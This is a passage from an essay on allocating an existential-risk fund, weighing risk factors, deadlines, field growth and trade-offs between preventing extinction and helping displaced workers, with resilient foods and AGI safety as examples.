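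Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken several layers at once risk factors. A regional war, for example, can make it harder for countries to cooperate on anything. Reducing a risk factor can be unusually valuable. A project that lowered c, g and e by 10 per cent each would lower the chance of extinction by 27 per cent. This is a good argument for some work on institutions, but an applicant would have to show that the project affected all three.

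### Deadlines and the speed of growth

The worked example assumes that money reduces risk immediately. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year for the next ten years, a defence that halves the risk but takes six years to build would remove about two percentage points in total. One that cuts the risk by a quarter but works from the start would remove about two and a half. The weaker defence is better unless the danger continues well after the ten years.

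Deadlines could also reverse the result for resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues expect the preparations to lose their value when AGI arrives, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better technology. If AGI arrived in five years, the preparations would be useful for only a quarter as long as the survey version assumes and a fifteenth as long as Sandberg's assumes. In Sandberg's version, that would be enough to make the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods less cost-effective than spending on AGI safety.

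Organisations also need time to hire people and use money well. If the resilience groups in the worked example could use only 20 well this year, the fund could give them 20 and put the other 80 into prevention. That would leave 0.22 of the risk instead of 0.20, which would be better than giving the groups money they would waste. The fund could instead save the remaining 23 of the resilience money for next year, but it would do nothing in the meantime.

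Some fields can grow faster than others. Denkenberger and colleagues want to spend most of the money for resilient foods within a few years, partly because a funder could recruit existing experts, such as biofuel engineers who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar. Biodefence funders can likewise recruit epidemiologists and ventilation engineers. Alignment research has fewer experienced people to draw on, so funders may have to pay for training before they pay for large projects.

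### Harms short of extinction

The models so far have a single objective, which is to reduce the risk of extinction. Retraining an office worker does almost nothing to reduce that risk, so it would get no money under these models, however well it worked. A fund that also wants to help displaced workers needs a second objective, and it has to decide how much progress on one it would give up for progress on the other.

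Suppose a fund has $10 million left, which could support either a safety project that would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 1 million or a training programme that would help 2,000 people find work. Choosing the training programme implies that helping 2 billion people find work would be worth at least as much as preventing certain extinction. A board member who thinks preventing extinction is worth more should vote for the safety project.

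Market prices can't determine how to divide the budget, because human survival is the extreme case of something for which money can't buy a perfect substitute. Ehrlich and Becker's theory deals with losses that have a market value, such as a burned house. In 1977 the economists Cook and Graham pointed out that it left out unique or irreplaceable things.

Disagreements about values are also easy to confuse with disagreements about facts. If the safety project would lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10 million, the break-even point rises from 2 billion people to 20 billion. Two board members could value human survival equally and still vote differently because one expects the project to reduce the risk by ten times as much. If each writes down the value they place on survival and the reduction they expect before the vote, they can see whether they need better evidence about the project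 or a decision about what the fund is for.
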